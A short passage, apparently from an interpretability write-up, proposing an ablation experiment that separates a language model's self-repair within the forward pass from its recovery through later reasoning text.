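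A researcher could separate self-repair within the forward pass from recovery through the text with a small extension of that experiment. They would cut a trace just before an important result and disable the heads that normally help the model produce that result. They would then measure the probability of the correct next token twice, once with all later components frozen and once with them free to respond. The difference is self-repair within the forward pass. Next, they would keep the heads disabled and let the model write on to an answer. If it gets the result wrong at first and corrects it several sentences later, that correction is recovery through the text. For comparison, the researcher could supply the correct result at the cut and let the model continue with the same heads disabled. This would show how much of the remaining loss comes from the missing result and how much from reasoning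 without those heads.
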